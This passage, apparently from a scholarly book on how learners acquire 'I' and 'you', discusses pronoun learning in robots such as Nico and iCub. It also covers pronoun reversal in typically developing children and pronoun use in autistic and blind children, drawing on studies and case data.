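and adds up the results. The four cells are "I" with the speaker, "I" with someone else, other words with the speaker, and other words with someone else. They contribute 5.33, 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33, which makes 12. The program discards "is being spoken to", because it goes with "I" less often than chance would predict. "Has the ball" is true of everyone the sentences are about, so it gets no credit. That leaves "is speaking", which is well above 3.84, the level the program requires before it stores a definition.

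The method also tolerates mistakes. If the camera once places the ball with the wrong player, so that "is speaking" fits only three of the four uses of "I", that meaning's score falls to 8, which is still the highest. Nico needed this tolerance because it misjudged which way a player was facing in 22.5 to 30 per cent of sentences, mostly because its vision and speech systems were not synchronized.

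Gold and Scassellati ran the game with three pairs of people, for 40 recognised sentences each. One member of each pair was an experimenter, because volunteers playing together tended to act and speak too quickly for the robot. By the end of every run, Nico had the right definitions of "I", "you" and both players' names. The table shows the sentence from which each definition was consistently right.

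| Pair (other player's initials) | "I" | "you" |
|---|---|---|
| E. K. | 2 | 30 |
| J. H. | 17 | 36 |
| M. D. | 4 | 7 |

Three pairs are too few to estimate how many sentences the method typically needs, but Nico learned "you" later than "I" each time. According to Oshima-Takane, "you" is hard because a child who is always the addressee never hears it refer to anyone else. Nico constantly heard "you" refer to different people, but it had to judge where the speaker was looking to identify the addressee, and its cameras did this badly. For "I", it needed only the speaker's location. Children must also notice whom people are talking to, so this could add to their difficulty with "you" even when they overhear plenty of conversation.

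In a second experiment, the players said "I am" and "You are" followed by a name. Using the pronouns and names from the first game, Nico learned that "am" and "are" express identity. It interpreted "am" correctly from the first sentence with every pair. This is good evidence that it had learned usable meanings, since it could interpret sentences made entirely of words it had lacked at the start.

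Working out the referent seems essential to the method. Gold, Doniec and colleagues (2009) extended the system to words such as "he", "this" and "that" in *Robotic vocabulary building using extension inference and implicit contrast*, and found that its definitions were worse without this step. That fits Oshima-Takane's two-step account of how children learn.

### When the learner misjudges who is meant

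A mistake in the first step can cause a mistake in the second. In an earlier paper, *Using context and sensory data to learn first and second person pronouns*, Gold and Scassellati (2006) applied the counting method to a transcript of a parent and child from the CHILDES archive. The program learned that "I" refers to the speaker, but it learned "you" only when the researchers specified that questions about wanting something are about the addressee. A wrong assumption about these questions could lead the program to reverse the pronouns.

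If Lily's father asks "Do you want juice?" and she thinks the question is about him, she will take "you" to mean the speaker. Enough such cases would teach her to say "you" when she wants juice herself. The program did no worse at counting than before, and it had no trouble telling people apart. So a learner can reverse pronouns because of one mistaken belief about a common kind of question. The result doesn't show that any child makes this mistake, but it adds a possible cause to those that depend on self-awareness or on overhearing too little speech.

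Pointeau, Petit and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of the use of pronouns and names*, took a related approach with the humanoid robot iCub. Their system tracked the word used as a sentence's subject, the speaker, the addressee and the agent (whoever performs the action). After a learning phase, it could work out any one of these from the other three, or at least rule out some answers. For example, it could choose "I" when the speaker was also the agent, and it could identify the agent from the speaker and the word "I". It therefore used the same learned associations to produce and understand pronouns. Wechsler expects these two abilities to be separable in children, because he thinks understanding "I" requires mind-reading. The system needed no mind-reading, but only because its sensors had already identified the speaker and the addressee.

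### What the designers supplied

All these learners started with a good deal of help. The networks received the three roles on separate inputs, so they never had to find the speaker. The earlier model in *A connectionist model of the learning of personal pronouns in English* (Shultz, Buckingham and Oshima-Takane, 1994) likewise chose between "me" and "you" based on who filled each role. Nico did have to locate the speaker by sound, but whenever anyone spoke, its software recorded who was telling what to whom. Its list of possible meanings therefore included "the one speaking" and "the one spoken to" from the beginning, and the robot had to choose the right items from that list without having to come up with the idea of a speech role.

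Any learner must begin with some range of possible meanings, so giving the robot one is an objection only if children lack the same starting point. An infant who looks from one parent to the other as they take turns talking may already treat speakers as special. Gold and Scassellati did not present their system as a model of how anyone learns a first word, and it isn't one, because the robot already understands "got the ball". But the experiment does show that a learner who can follow who is talking to whom, and who understands the rest of a simple sentence, needs no further insight into selves to learn what "I" means.

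A deeper problem with the networks is that they never had to recognise that they were the ones speaking, which is the step the philosophers' argument depended on. A network received a number for the speaker and produced the pronoun that speaker should use, whether the number stood for the mother or the child. The number 0 stood for the child only because the researchers interpreted it that way. If they had decided afterwards that 0 was a cousin and that the real child wasn't in the conversations, every calculation would have been the same.

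Five networks needed no third phase, so observation can teach the rule well enough to cover a speaker who has never spoken before. This is an important part of what Lily must do, but it doesn't address the concern of those who defend prior self-awareness, because predicting what a new speaker will call herself is different from being that speaker.

Nico's software comes closer, since it had a symbol, *n*, for the robot itself. When a speaker's face pointed towards the camera, the system recorded that the speaker was addressing *n*. The designers built in this connection, rather than having Nico learn it from conversation. It works because the camera is in Nico's head, so a person looking straight into it is normally looking at Nico. If Perry's term can be applied to a robot, Nico had a little primitive self-knowledge before it learned either pronoun, though it had nothing like a self-concept.

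### A robot that says "I" of itself

The game of catch tested whether Nico found the right definitions by watching other people, not whether it could use "I" for itself, but an earlier version of the system did use it that way. In *Social Development*, Scassellati, Crick and colleagues (2006) explain why they didn't simply teach the robot its own pronouns. Like Lily, a robot that hears "This is you" in front of a mirror can't know that it shouldn't call itself "you". Nico therefore learned the pronouns by observing other people, and the researchers then connected this system to one that distinguished Nico's body from other people's.

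The second system relied on timing. After the robot sends a command to its arm, its camera registers the movement with a characteristic delay. Anything that moves after that delay is probably the robot, including an arm in a mirror. With both systems, Nico could answer certain questions about what it had done. For example, Scassellati and his colleagues report that it said "I caught the ball" when it had caught it.

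The robot Nico learned the rule for "I" from other people's conversations and then used the word for itself, which the networks could not do. But observation supplied only part of this ability. To say "I caught the ball" truthfully, Nico had to determine that the arm it saw catching the ball was its own. It had learned to recognise its arm by moving it, and could not have learned this by listening to other people.

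A later version shows that this recognition requires little. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (2007), Gold and Scassellati gave Nico three models of what it saw: an inanimate object, itself, and another living thing. Nico watched its own arm for four minutes and learned that the probability of the arm appearing to move at any moment was about 0.73 when its motors were running and about 0.11 when they were still. For inanimate objects, the probability was about 0.02 whether or not the motors were running.

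Suppose something moves at three successive moments while Nico's motors are running. Nico starts by giving "self" a probability of 0.1 and "inanimate" 0.8, and multiplies each by the chance of what it has seen:

self: 0.1 × 0.73³ ≈ 0.039

inanimate: 0.8 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.0000064

"Self" is now about 6,000 times as likely as "inanimate". To rule out another person, Nico needs to observe the thing while Nico's own motors are still. A juggler will keep moving, which doesn't fit Nico's model of itself well. In each of 20 runs, Nico classified its mirror image as itself after one complete arm movement, and correctly classified the experimenter as someone else.

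Nico's model of other people was a copy of its model of itself, except that it had to estimate when their "motors" were running. In a very thin sense, it treated itself as one moving thing among others, but only because its designers had copied the model. Gold and Scassellati doubt that recognising oneself in a mirror demonstrates self-awareness, and Gold complained to the Yale Daily News that people often overstate what robots' programs can do.

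Both sides can therefore find support in Nico. Someone who thinks observation is enough can point out that the robot learned what "I" means from people and used it correctly without a self-concept. A defender of prior self-awareness can reply that Nico could apply the word to itself correctly only because it had another source of information about itself. These claims are compatible if the awareness that must come first is as modest as Bermúdez's bodily awareness or Perry's primitive self-knowledge. Nico counts against the stronger claim that a learner must have a self-concept before it can produce "I" in the right situations for the right reason.

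It is harder to say whether Nico knew it was referring to itself when it said "I". Anderson and Perlis would look at how its symbol for itself is connected to its actions. Nico had a connection from action to symbol, since its own motor commands led it to report "I caught the ball". Perry's discovery in the supermarket showed the opposite connection, from thought to action. A comparable test would be to tell Nico "You are about to knock over the cup" and see whether it stops its arm.

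## Why some children say "you" for themselves

Nico's designers had the robot learn pronouns from other people's conversations so that it wouldn't call itself "you". Some children do make this mistake, known as pronoun reversal, occasionally for months. At 26 months, an American girl named Naima had fruit on her face and told her mother, "There's blueberry on your face." Some psychologists once blamed reversal on a failure to tell oneself apart from other people, but they were writing mainly about autistic and blind children. If they were right, reversal would show what happens to "I" and "you" when self-awareness is missing. But a child might also reverse pronouns because she has learned the wrong rule for "you", or because she is repeating one of her mother's sentences.

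### How common it is

Most typically developing children reverse a pronoun now and then, but few do it regularly. In *"You're telling me!" The prevalence and predictors of pronoun reversals in children*, Naigles, Cheng and colleagues (2016) recorded 18 typically developing children playing with their mothers for half an hour every four months. Over the first three visits, when the children were about 20 to 28 months old, they reversed 1.67 per cent of their pronouns on average, or less than one reversal per child. Over the last three, at about 32 to 40 months, they reversed 0.68 per cent. Eleven children made reversals at only one of the six visits, and five did so at two. Only one child reversed more than a quarter of their pronouns at any visit.

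A child can have a low percentage of reversals and still misunderstand a pronoun. Suppose Lily uses "I" correctly 95 times and says "you" five times, always meaning herself. She has reversed only 5 per cent of her pronouns, but she has never used "you" correctly. So although the figures show that listeners rarely hear reversals, some of the children may not have known the rule.

Children who talk early seem to reverse pronouns more. Dale and Crain-Thoreson found that 17 of 30 early talkers aged 20 months made at least one reversal in two hours of observation, though the researchers described the errors as sporadic. Evans and Demuth point out that the reversers also used "you" and "your" correctly more often than the non-reversers used them at all.

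Regular reversal is harder to find. *Are palm reversals the pronoun reversals of sign language?* reports that Loveland's 1984 study included 11 children aged 24 to 27 months, none of whom reversed often or consistently. Caët and Morgenstern found few reversals in Madeleine and Anaé. Evans and Demuth found two regular reversers among the six children they had recordings of, but these two were the most advanced talkers in the group. Typically developing children who reverse pronouns mostly do so before the age of two and a half.

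Blackwell (2007), in *Power and Solidarity Revisited*, argues that pronoun reversal is much more common than researchers acknowledge, and that they often publish examples without remarking on them. The linguist Michael Halliday quoted a boy, Nigel, asking for "Mummy" to "get fóryou scrambled egg", and translated "fóryou" as "for me" without commenting on the pronoun. In a family recording, 26-month-old Evelyn told her father "You can't open it" when she meant that she couldn't open the door. Blackwell also notes that the youngest child in one comparison group was already 29 months old, so the researcher could have missed an earlier phase of reversal.

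These are good reasons to suspect that some counts are too low. But a collection of examples doesn't show how often children get the pronouns right, and Naigles and her colleagues heard very few reversals, even though they were looking for them and observed children from 20 months.

### The best-documented cases

Most of what researchers know about regular reversal comes from a handful of children. Three of them have published error rates.

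| Child | Age in months | "You" forms that meant the child | "I" forms that meant the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 23 | 100% | 94% |
| Naima | 19–28 | 93% | 5% |
| Ethan | 17–35 | 79% | 13% |

In *Analysis of pronominal errors*, Oshima-Takane (1992) followed a boy named David from 19 to 34 months. David is the only child Oshima-Takane observed reversing his pronouns until about the time of a trip abroad. He began using the pronouns at about 20 months, consistently got them wrong from 23 to 28 months, and had mastered them by 34 months. He made the same mistake when listening, taking "you" to mean himself and "I" to mean the person he was talking with.

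Evans and Demuth studied two children, Naima and Ethan, who both said their first words at 11 months and had no brothers or sisters at the time. Naima reversed "you" from the month she began using it and stopped abruptly after 28 months. Ethan was still reversing when the recordings ended at 35 months. At five, he was diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, so he can't be treated as an example of typical development, but comparing the two children is useful because their error rates look so alike.

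Other case studies don't give comparable figures. Chiat's 1982 study described Matthew, a typically developing boy who often but not consistently reversed pronouns in both directions, yet seemed to understand them well. Chiat had recordings of his speech only from 28 to 29 months, so it is unclear how long the reversals lasted. Naomi Schiff-Myers reported that her daughter Lauren reversed pronouns between 19 and 25 months.

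In *The self as other*, Morgenstern (2012) studied two French boys. Between 27 and 31 months, "tu" ("you") made up 12 per cent of the words that Guillaume used for himself as the subject of a sentence. At the same age, Léonard called himself "il" ("he") over 20 per cent of the time. Léonard's habit may have a similar cause to Guillaume's, though it isn't pronoun reversal in the usual sense because he didn't swap "I" and "you".

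### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict different patterns of error.

| Explanation | What the child is doing | Errors we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Name | treating "you" as a word for herself | nearly every "you", in speaking and in understanding, until she changes her rule |
| Copying | repeating an adult's sentence whole | many errors in copied sentences and few in new ones |
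| Perspective | failing to allow for the other person's position in the conversation | errors that disappear as she learns to take other points of view |
| Slip | losing track of a rule she knows | occasional errors, mainly in demanding sentences, which gradually become rarer |
| Voice | saying what somebody else would say about her | errors in praise, warnings and stories, with correct use elsewhere and good understanding |

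The name explanation and the perspective explanation could both be true of one child. The first describes what she thinks "you" means, and the second could be why she hasn't yet learned its actual meaning.

### "You" as a name

David fits the name explanation almost perfectly. He reversed both pronouns nearly every time, he misunderstood them when other people used them, and few of his errors were in imitated speech. The reversed rule fits everything that parents say directly to a child. Evans and Demuth knew of no direct evidence besides David for the full version of this explanation, in which both "I" and "you" have a fixed reference.

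Petitto, who studied these pronouns in American Sign Language, notes that errors with "you" and "me" need not occur at the same time. Evans and Demuth conclude that Naima had misunderstood only "you" and not "me". She took "you" to be another word for herself, like her name. If so, the 19 times she used "you" correctly between 19 and 28 months were slips, in which she said "you" by accident when she meant to use a different word.

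The percentages overstate how reliably she used "I", because they are grouped by the word she used. We can instead group the same pronouns by the person she or Ethan meant.

| Child | "I" forms for self | "You" forms for self | "I" forms for parent | "You" forms for parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naima | 245 | 243 | 13 | 19 |
| Ethan | 265 | 203 | 40 | 53 |

Naima called herself "I" and "you" about equally often. She used either word for a parent only 32 times, and 13 of those were "I" forms. Because she used nearly all her pronouns to talk about herself, only 5 per cent of her "I" forms were wrong.

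This still fits Evans and Demuth's explanation fairly well. If both "I" and "you" meant Naima, she mostly lacked a pronoun for her mother. Once she learned the rule for "you", she should have used pronouns for her mother more often. The share of her pronouns that referred to her parents rose from 6 per cent during the months of reversal to 18 per cent in the two months afterwards.

The way she stopped also suggests a change of rule. She used "you" forms for herself in 18 of 18 cases at 28 months and in none of 20 at 29 months. A child who gradually made fewer slips would be unlikely to go from always wrong to always right in a month. In the last recording with any reversals, she said she was reading "my flap book", corrected this to "your flap book", went back to "my", and settled on "this flap book".

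The reason the rule changed is less clear. The change came at about the time of a family holiday, and David's came at about the time of his trip, so both children may have had more chances to overhear adults calling each other "you". But they also stopped reversing consistently at almost exactly the same age, which could mean that some mental ability matured at about 28 months. With only two children, we can't separate these possible causes.

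Naima's younger sister also talked early and briefly reversed pronouns, even though she could overhear Naima. But apart from the set phrase "carry you", meaning "carry me", she had stopped by about 17 months, before the age at which Naima started. We would expect this if overheard speech helps a child correct the rule but doesn't always prevent the mistake.

### Copied sentences and slips

If a child wants help and repeats her father's "I'll help you", she reverses both pronouns, but she may have copied the whole sentence without choosing either one. Copying would also explain why children call themselves "you" more often than they call others "I". Caët and Morgenstern found that both mothers in their study talked about their daughters more than about themselves, so in most of the sentences a child could copy, she is "you".

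Schiff-Myers thought that copying explained Lauren's errors, which became rarer as she imitated less. Copying can't explain Naima's errors, because only 14 of her 256 reversed pronouns were in sentences she had copied from a parent. It is also unclear whether children who imitate more are more likely to reverse pronouns. Dale and Crain-Thoreson found that over half of the reversals in their sample were in imitated speech, but the children who reversed pronouns imitated no more than those who didn't.

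Copying was only one cause of Ethan's reversals, since more than half of them were not in copied sentences. Evans and Demuth's totals and test results imply that he reversed about three-quarters of his pronouns when repeating a parent's words, either immediately or from memory. He reversed 39 per cent in ordinary remarks and only about 15 per cent in requests. When his mother asked "Should we trace your hand?", he replied "Trace your hand?", but when he wanted something from her he could correctly say "You put on". The words themselves may explain part of the difference, since requests often begin with "I want" or "Can I", and he seldom got "I" wrong.

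Some reversals are probably just slips. Dale and Crain-Thoreson found that early talkers reversed more in sentences with two participants who could have swapped places. In "I carry you," for example, either person could do the carrying, but in "Lily is eating the apple," only Lily could be eating. A child who is busy putting together a sentence like "I carry you" may forget to change the "you" she hears for herself to "I" or "me."

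A slip is the most plausible explanation when a child makes one or two reversals in an afternoon. It is a poor explanation for David and Naima, who would have had to make the same slip nearly every time they said "you". Naima's reversed pronouns did occur in slightly longer sentences than her correct ones, averaging 6.0 words rather than 5.4. But almost all her reversed pronouns were "you" forms and almost all her correct ones were "I" forms, so the difference may only reflect the kinds of sentence in which she used each word.

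### Trouble with other people's perspectives

Several researchers connect reversal with a child's grasp of other points of view. Blackwell reports that in Loveland's study, the children who passed every test of spatial perspective made no pronoun errors, and those who failed only the hardest test made few. In 1999 Marcelle Ricard and her colleagues reported that children aged 22 to 30 months who knew what another person could and couldn't see were better at using and understanding pronouns.

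Parents have also noticed children starting to use pronouns correctly around the time they take on roles in pretend play. Lauren did so at 25 months, when she was starting to play roles. In *What do kids know about pronouns?*, a linguist describes her son, who was not quite two and a half. When a strand of her hair fell across his face, he said "Put my hair on your nose", then "your hair on your nose", and finally the correct "your hair on my nose". Two months later he had stopped reversing pronouns and was playing many more games in which he took on different roles.

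Two-year-olds are getting better at almost everything, so a change in pronouns and a change in play at about the same age don't show that one caused the other. The perspective explanation also has to specify how much understanding of other people is necessary. Wechsler proposes a developed theory of mind, which seems to be more than children need. Naima and David stopped consistently reversing pronouns more than a year before the age at which he thinks children have one, and most children never reverse them much at all. If perspective matters, the ability involved is more likely the simpler one of tracking what another person can see.

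Wechsler's theory also doesn't explain why a child would call other people "I", which David did almost every time he used the word.

Evans and Demuth suggest that reversal depends on the order in which abilities develop. Naima began using pronouns so early that she may not yet have had the social understanding to use them correctly. A child who talks later may have that understanding by the time she starts using pronouns. This would explain why reversal, which can look like a sign of delay, is associated with talking early.

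### Speaking in someone else's voice

Chiat suggested that Matthew wasn't making mistakes. He said things like "When you're a big boy you can go to play tennis", meaning himself. A parent might say this to a boy, and Chiat found that many of Matthew's reversals came in threats, warnings, predictions and permissions of the kind he would hear from adults. On this view, the pronoun would be correct if an adult were saying the sentence to him. Chiat argued that he wasn't merely repeating what he had heard, because he also reversed pronouns in sentences he had made up.

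Guillaume's "tu" follows a similar pattern. He put on his father's shoes, took a few steps and said "bravo tu marches!" ("well done, you're walking!"). After eating a peanut he told himself "t'as avalé encore!" ("you've swallowed again!"), and when he stopped at the edge of a road he said "tu traverses pas" ("don't cross"). His mother carried on the conversation without asking whom he meant. Léonard used "il" ("he") for himself only when telling a story, such as how "he" had hit a boy called David at nursery. He looked away from his parents while telling it, as if he were watching the scene.

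The boys seem to have picked up these voices at home. Léonard's mother, a writer, made up stories in which she called him "he", while Guillaume's mother never spoke to him in the third person.

This explanation is hard to tell apart from copying. Guillaume may have heard "bravo, tu marches" often enough to say it whenever somebody walked well. Morgenstern accepts that Guillaume's early reversals were a kind of echo and thinks he began to play with other people's words only later. At 31 months he gave a wrong answer about the colour of some toys. When his mother said it wasn't true, he laughed and said "t'es menteur!" ("you're a liar!") about himself. This looks like a joke, and it was the last time in the recordings that he used "tu" for himself.

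The explanation can also be made to fit almost any sentence, because parents make so many remarks about their children. Naima's mother, for example, could easily have said "There's blueberry on your face". But if Naima had only sometimes been speaking as her mother, she should have called her mother "you" the rest of the time, and she hardly ever did. She also kept using "you" for herself when they discussed what she meant. When her mother asked whether a sentence with "you" meant that Naima wanted to nurse, Naima said yes and added "You do want."

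### What reversal reveals about self-awareness

At 23 months, David's "you" meant himself every time. If he had been confusing himself with his mother, it would sometimes have meant her. A child must know very well who is who to be so consistently wrong. Oshima-Takane tested three explanations, that David confused himself with others, that he was copying, and that he had learned a mistaken rule, and concluded that he had the rule wrong. He was like someone who has learned the words "left" and "right" the wrong way round and can tell the two sides apart but uses the wrong word for each.

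This argument shows that a child can pick herself out from other people, but not that she knows the person is herself, since Anscombe's "A"-users can also pick out the right body. Naima's requests are better evidence that a child knows this. When she said "You want Mommy to get Naima's nursie for you", she wanted to nurse and was asking to, rather than reporting what she had concluded from watching a girl called Naima. Like the man who calls himself "Dances With Wolves", she was using other words to express what adults express with "I". If this is right, a child can knowingly refer to herself before she has the rule for "you", and even with the wrong pronoun. Her request doesn't require her to think of herself as one person among others, so it isn't evidence of a full self-concept.

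A child who also calls other people "I" is not necessarily more confused. David did this, and his errors were the most orderly of all because he had exchanged "I" and "you". Ethan's errors are harder to explain because he used both words for both people. He chose an "I" form 57 per cent of the time when he meant himself and 43 per cent of the time when he meant his mother, so a listener could learn little from the pronoun alone about whom he meant.

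Even so, the rest of what Ethan said usually made clear whom he meant. Evans and Demuth worked out whom each pronoun referred to from the situation and his mother's replies. Ethan could say "Dad gave me that ring" about his mother's ring, and she could tell that "me" meant her. His errors also depended on what he was using the sentence to do, which suggests that he had trouble adjusting other people's words rather than trouble knowing which person he was.

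Evans and Demuth left out any pronoun whose reference they couldn't settle, which weakens this evidence. They excluded 16 per cent of Naima's pronouns and 21 per cent of Ethan's. If a child really did confuse herself with her mother, some of her sentences would probably be impossible to interpret, so this method would remove them. Ordinary conversation with toddlers also produces many unclear sentences, so the exclusions are not evidence of confusion. But because of them, the case against confusion rests more securely on David, whose understanding Oshima-Takane tested, than on Naima and Ethan, whose speech was only recorded.

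When a child reverses "I" and "you" only sometimes, the simplest explanation is that she slips in choosing the word. We can't infer that she has learned a mistaken rule, because she usually follows the right one. We also have no reason to think that her self-awareness comes and goes. It would have to fail during a difficult sentence and return before the next one, even though she still showed it in other ways throughout, such as by reaching for her own cup.

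Speaking in another person's voice might take more self-awareness than saying "I". If Guillaume was proud of walking in his father's shoes and imagined how his mother would see him, he was taking another person's attitude towards himself, which Mead thought is how children gain a self. But he may have only been repeating the words he usually heard when he walked well, which would require no such thought. We can't tell which from his "tu" alone, just as we can't tell from the

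toddler's "I do it" whether she is thinking about herself when she reaches for the zip.

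## Pronouns in autistic, blind and deaf children

In most toddlers, self-awareness, interest in other people's conversations and skill with language develop over the same months, so it is hard to tell which of them explains a mistake with "you". Autistic, blind and deaf children may help researchers separate the three. Autistic children tend to share attention with other people less than other children do. Blind children hear conversations but can't see whom a speaker is looking at. Deaf children who learn a sign language produce "me" and "you" by pointing at the person they mean.

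These comparisons are rough because the children differ from others in more than one way. Many autistic children also learn to talk late, and a blind baby cannot see her father's smile or where he is looking.

### Kanner's explanation

The psychiatrist Leo Kanner noticed pronoun reversal in 1943, when he wrote the first modern description of autism. Seven of his 11 patients reversed or confused pronouns. In Kanner's example, a mother says to her child, "Now I will give you your milk". When the child wants milk again, he repeats her sentence with the same intonation, using "you" to mean himself and "I" to mean his mother.

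Psychologists call such repetition echolalia, whether the child repeats a sentence at once or days later. If Kanner is right, the child uses the whole sentence to ask for milk without choosing the pronoun in it, much as a toddler may say "I do it" to get adults to leave her zip alone. So his request doesn't suggest that he is unsure who wants the milk.

Naigles and colleagues looked for echoing in recordings of 15 autistic boys playing with their mothers. They counted a reversal as imitative if it could have come from something an adult had said in the previous five turns. Over the first three visits, when the boys were about three years old on average, they reversed 5.9 per cent of their pronouns in imitative remarks and 2.8 per cent in other remarks. A year later the figures were 3.1 and 1.4 per cent. The difference between imitative and other remarks was not statistically significant,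 but the five-turn limit probably missed some echoes. If a boy repeated a sentence from the day before, as Kanner's child could have done, the researchers would not have counted it as imitative.

Still, echoing can't easily explain every case. One child in the study handed over a set of instruction cards and said "Those are what I want", meaning that the mother wanted them. The mother had been talking about what she was going to do, but she had not said that sentence.

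### How often autistic children reverse pronouns

Most later researchers have found less pronoun reversal than Kanner's account suggests. Rita Jordan tested 11 autistic children and adolescents in 1989, and Helen Tager-Flusberg published an analysis of recordings of six autistic boys in 1994. *Person-reference in autism spectrum disorder* (2020) covers a larger sample and also reports that the children used more pronouns as they grew older.

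| Source | Autistic children | Age | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanner | 11 | 3½ to 6 | 7 children reversed or confused pronouns |
| Jordan | 11 | 6 to 16 | 3 children |
| Tager-Flusberg | 6 | 3 to 9 | 13.2% of pronouns |
| Naigles and colleagues, early visits | 15 | about 3 | 6.4% of pronouns |
| Naigles and colleagues, later visits | 15 | about 4 | 4.2% of pronouns |
| *Person-reference in autism spectrum disorder* | 38 | about 4 | 1 child |

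These figures don't all measure the same thing. A count of children who reverse pronouns doesn't distinguish a boy who does it once from one who does it a hundred times, and Kanner was describing children whose behaviour had struck him as unusual.

Autistic children seem to reverse pronouns more than others. In the study by Naigles and colleagues, the typically developing children reversed fewer than 2 per cent of their pronouns. They were about a year younger than the autistic boys but had similar language skills. The autistic boys still reversed more when the researchers compared only the children whose language matched most closely. But the percentages are based on small numbers of reversals. The autistic boys averaged fewer than two over the first three visits and about three over the last three.

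Some of the low reversal rates may understate children's difficulties with pronouns. A child who avoids pronouns can't reverse them, and Naigles and colleagues left out autistic children who never used any. They also excluded pronouns whose reference they couldn't work out, which made up 12.9 per cent of the autistic boys' "I" and "you" forms but 4.5 per cent of the other children's.

Gernsbacher, Morson and Grace (2016), in *Language and Speech in Autism*, examine the common belief that pronoun reversal and echolalia are unique to autism. Typically developing children do both, as Naima and Lauren did, so neither is evidence of something that only autistic children lack. Most of the autistic children in these samples also used the right pronoun the large majority of the time, which would be hard to explain if they reversed pronouns because they had no sense of self.

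Naigles and colleagues suggest instead that reversal happens when a child's language is ahead of his social development, as Evans and Demuth proposed for early talkers. The autistic boys started conversations about shared objects less often than other children, even when the two groups had similar language. Autistic boys with larger vocabularies made fewer imitative reversals. Those who spent more time in shared attention that they had initiated with their mothers also made fewer, though this finding is less certain.

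This result gives their suggestion only weak support. The researchers ran eight such analyses, and only one was significant. If the analyses were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would be significant about a third of the time. The vocabulary finding also fits the suggestion poorly. If two boys share attention equally well, the one with the larger vocabulary has the wider gap between language and social skill, yet according to the analysis he should make fewer reversals.

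### Names instead of pronouns

Older autistic children rarely reverse pronouns in experiments, but they often use names where others would use pronouns. In 1994 Anthony Lee, Peter Hobson and Shulamuth Chiat showed participants photographs of themselves and asked who was in them. Ten of 12 autistic participants, aged 8 to 19, gave their own names, as did four of 12 matched participants without autism. In an earlier picture task by Jordan, eight of 11 autistic children used their own names, compared with four of 22 other children with similar language ability.

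Lee and his co-authors thought the autistic participants might have had a "relatively detached, almost third-person attitude" to the photographs. The other participants seemed to care about the person in the photograph as "me". On this view, a pronoun both picks people out and expresses how they experience themselves.

Hobson has a broader explanation of why pronouns are hard for autistic children. He thinks a child normally identifies with the people who talk to her. When Lily's mother says "I'm thirsty", Lily understands that her mother is speaking from her own position, and that she could say the same words from hers. A child who identifies less with speakers may connect their words with the situation instead, so that "Now I will give you your milk" becomes the sentence that goes with milk, whoever says it. Kanner explained pronoun reversal by echoing, but Hobson can treat both as results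 of the child's difficulty in identifying with speakers.

The photographs are weak evidence for this view. "Lily" is a correct answer to "Who is this?", and a child who gives it has recognised herself. Crane's "Dances With Wolves" showed that someone can also use a name to express the kind of thought that others express with "I". Autistic participants in the experiment chose a name more often, but the detachment is the researchers' interpretation of that choice.

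In a study by Lee and colleagues, teachers reported that 17 of 25 autistic pupils sometimes confused "I" and "you" in daily life, but only three reversed them during the experiments. Naigles and colleagues report that school-age autistic children have also scored close to the maximum on tests of whether they could tell "you" from "me". Many of these children seem to know the rule but sometimes fail to apply it, which is hard to explain if they lack a self-concept. Hobson's view doesn't require that they lack one, since he is concerned with how a child relates her own standpoint to other people's.

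Jordan suggested a simpler reason for the names: adults may use them more with autistic children because they sense that pronouns are confusing. Mothers may do something similar long before a diagnosis. *Personal pronoun usage in maternal input to infants* examines recordings of mothers talking to 19 infants aged 3 to 19 months, some at high risk of autism. The high-risk infants heard "you" less often, relative to their own names, than the others. This could help explain why autistic children later prefer names. It would not obviously make them reverse pronouns, though, since mixing names with pronouns seemed to help the children in the CHILDES recordings.

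### Conversations autistic children may have missed

Oshima-Takane and Benaroya proposed in 1989 that autistic children, like other children, make pronoun errors because they don't observe enough speech addressed to other people. They repeated Oshima-Takane's comparison of addressed speech alone with a combination of addressed and overheard speech. They also recorded how closely autistic children attended to the pronouns and how the children imitated them.

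They found clear evidence for their explanation with "you", the word for which overhearing should matter most. They concluded that the errors fit within normal language development.

The experiment shows that autistic children can benefit from watching others, which counts against any view that they must acquire a different sense of self before they can learn the rule. It doesn't show that missed conversations caused their errors, because watching others could help even if the errors had another cause.

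Hobson and Oshima-Takane may both be partly right. If an autistic boy pays less attention when his parents talk to each other, his social development could be why he misses the evidence for what "you" means. Their explanations lead to different predictions only for a child who follows other people's conversations closely. Oshima-Takane would expect him to learn "you" at about the usual rate for his level of language. Hobson would expect him to keep having difficulty if he follows the conversations without identifying with the speakers.

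The data on autistic children favour ordinary causes of pronoun reversal, including echoing and limited language, over the absence of a self-concept. They don't rule out that the way autistic children relate to other people also contributes. All the autistic boys whom Naigles and colleagues recorded were receiving at least five hours of behavioural therapy a week, and any teaching about pronouns in that therapy could have lowered their rate of reversal.

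### Blind children

In the 1970s the psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg and her colleague Edna Adelson argued that blind children are slow to learn "I" because they are slow to form an idea of themselves. They followed a girl they called Kathie, blind from birth, whose language was otherwise developing well. At three she still confused the pronouns and couldn't represent herself in pretend play. In her fifth year she began to use "I" reliably, and at about the same time she became able to represent herself in play.

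Fraiberg and Adelson's explanation was that sight makes it much easier to form an idea of oneself. Lily can see that she has hands like her mother's and watch herself and her mother use a spoon. A blind girl has to discover this likeness by touch and sound, so she may take longer to think of herself as one person among others.

More recent evidence also indicates that blind children learn these pronouns late. According to *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, they seem to start using pronouns productively only at around the age of four and make many reversals with both "I" and "you". Yet the rest of their grammar, including complex sentences, develops much as in sighted children, so a general delay in language can't easily explain the difficulty.

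But a blind child also lacks information that sighted children use to learn pronouns. Suppose Lily is blind and sitting between her parents when her father asks "Are you cold?" She knows from his voice that he is speaking, but she can't see him look at her mother. Lily can work out whom he meant if her mother answers aloud, but she may never know if her mother only nods.

On Oshima-Takane's account, blindness should make "you" especially hard to learn, since a child needs to know whom the speaker is addressing to discover that the word is not her name. "I" should be easier, because she can hear from their voices that different people use it. The robot Nico, which often misjudged whom people were facing, also learned "you" later than "I". Fraiberg and Adelson should expect "I" to be hard even for a blind child who always knows who is talking to whom.

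The reversals fit both explanations. A child who has learned the fully reversed rule, as David had, will call herself "you" and other people "I", so her mistakes with "I" may come from misunderstanding "you". The normal development of the rest of grammar also fits both, because each predicts trouble with pronouns in particular.

Kathie's play is also weaker evidence than it seems. A sighted child can see that a doll looks like a small person, but a blind child must learn this by touch, from cloth or plastic that feels nothing like a warm, moving person. So she may be slow to use a doll to represent herself because she is slow to understand dolls. And when two abilities appear together in one girl, either could have helped the other, or both could have depended on something else.

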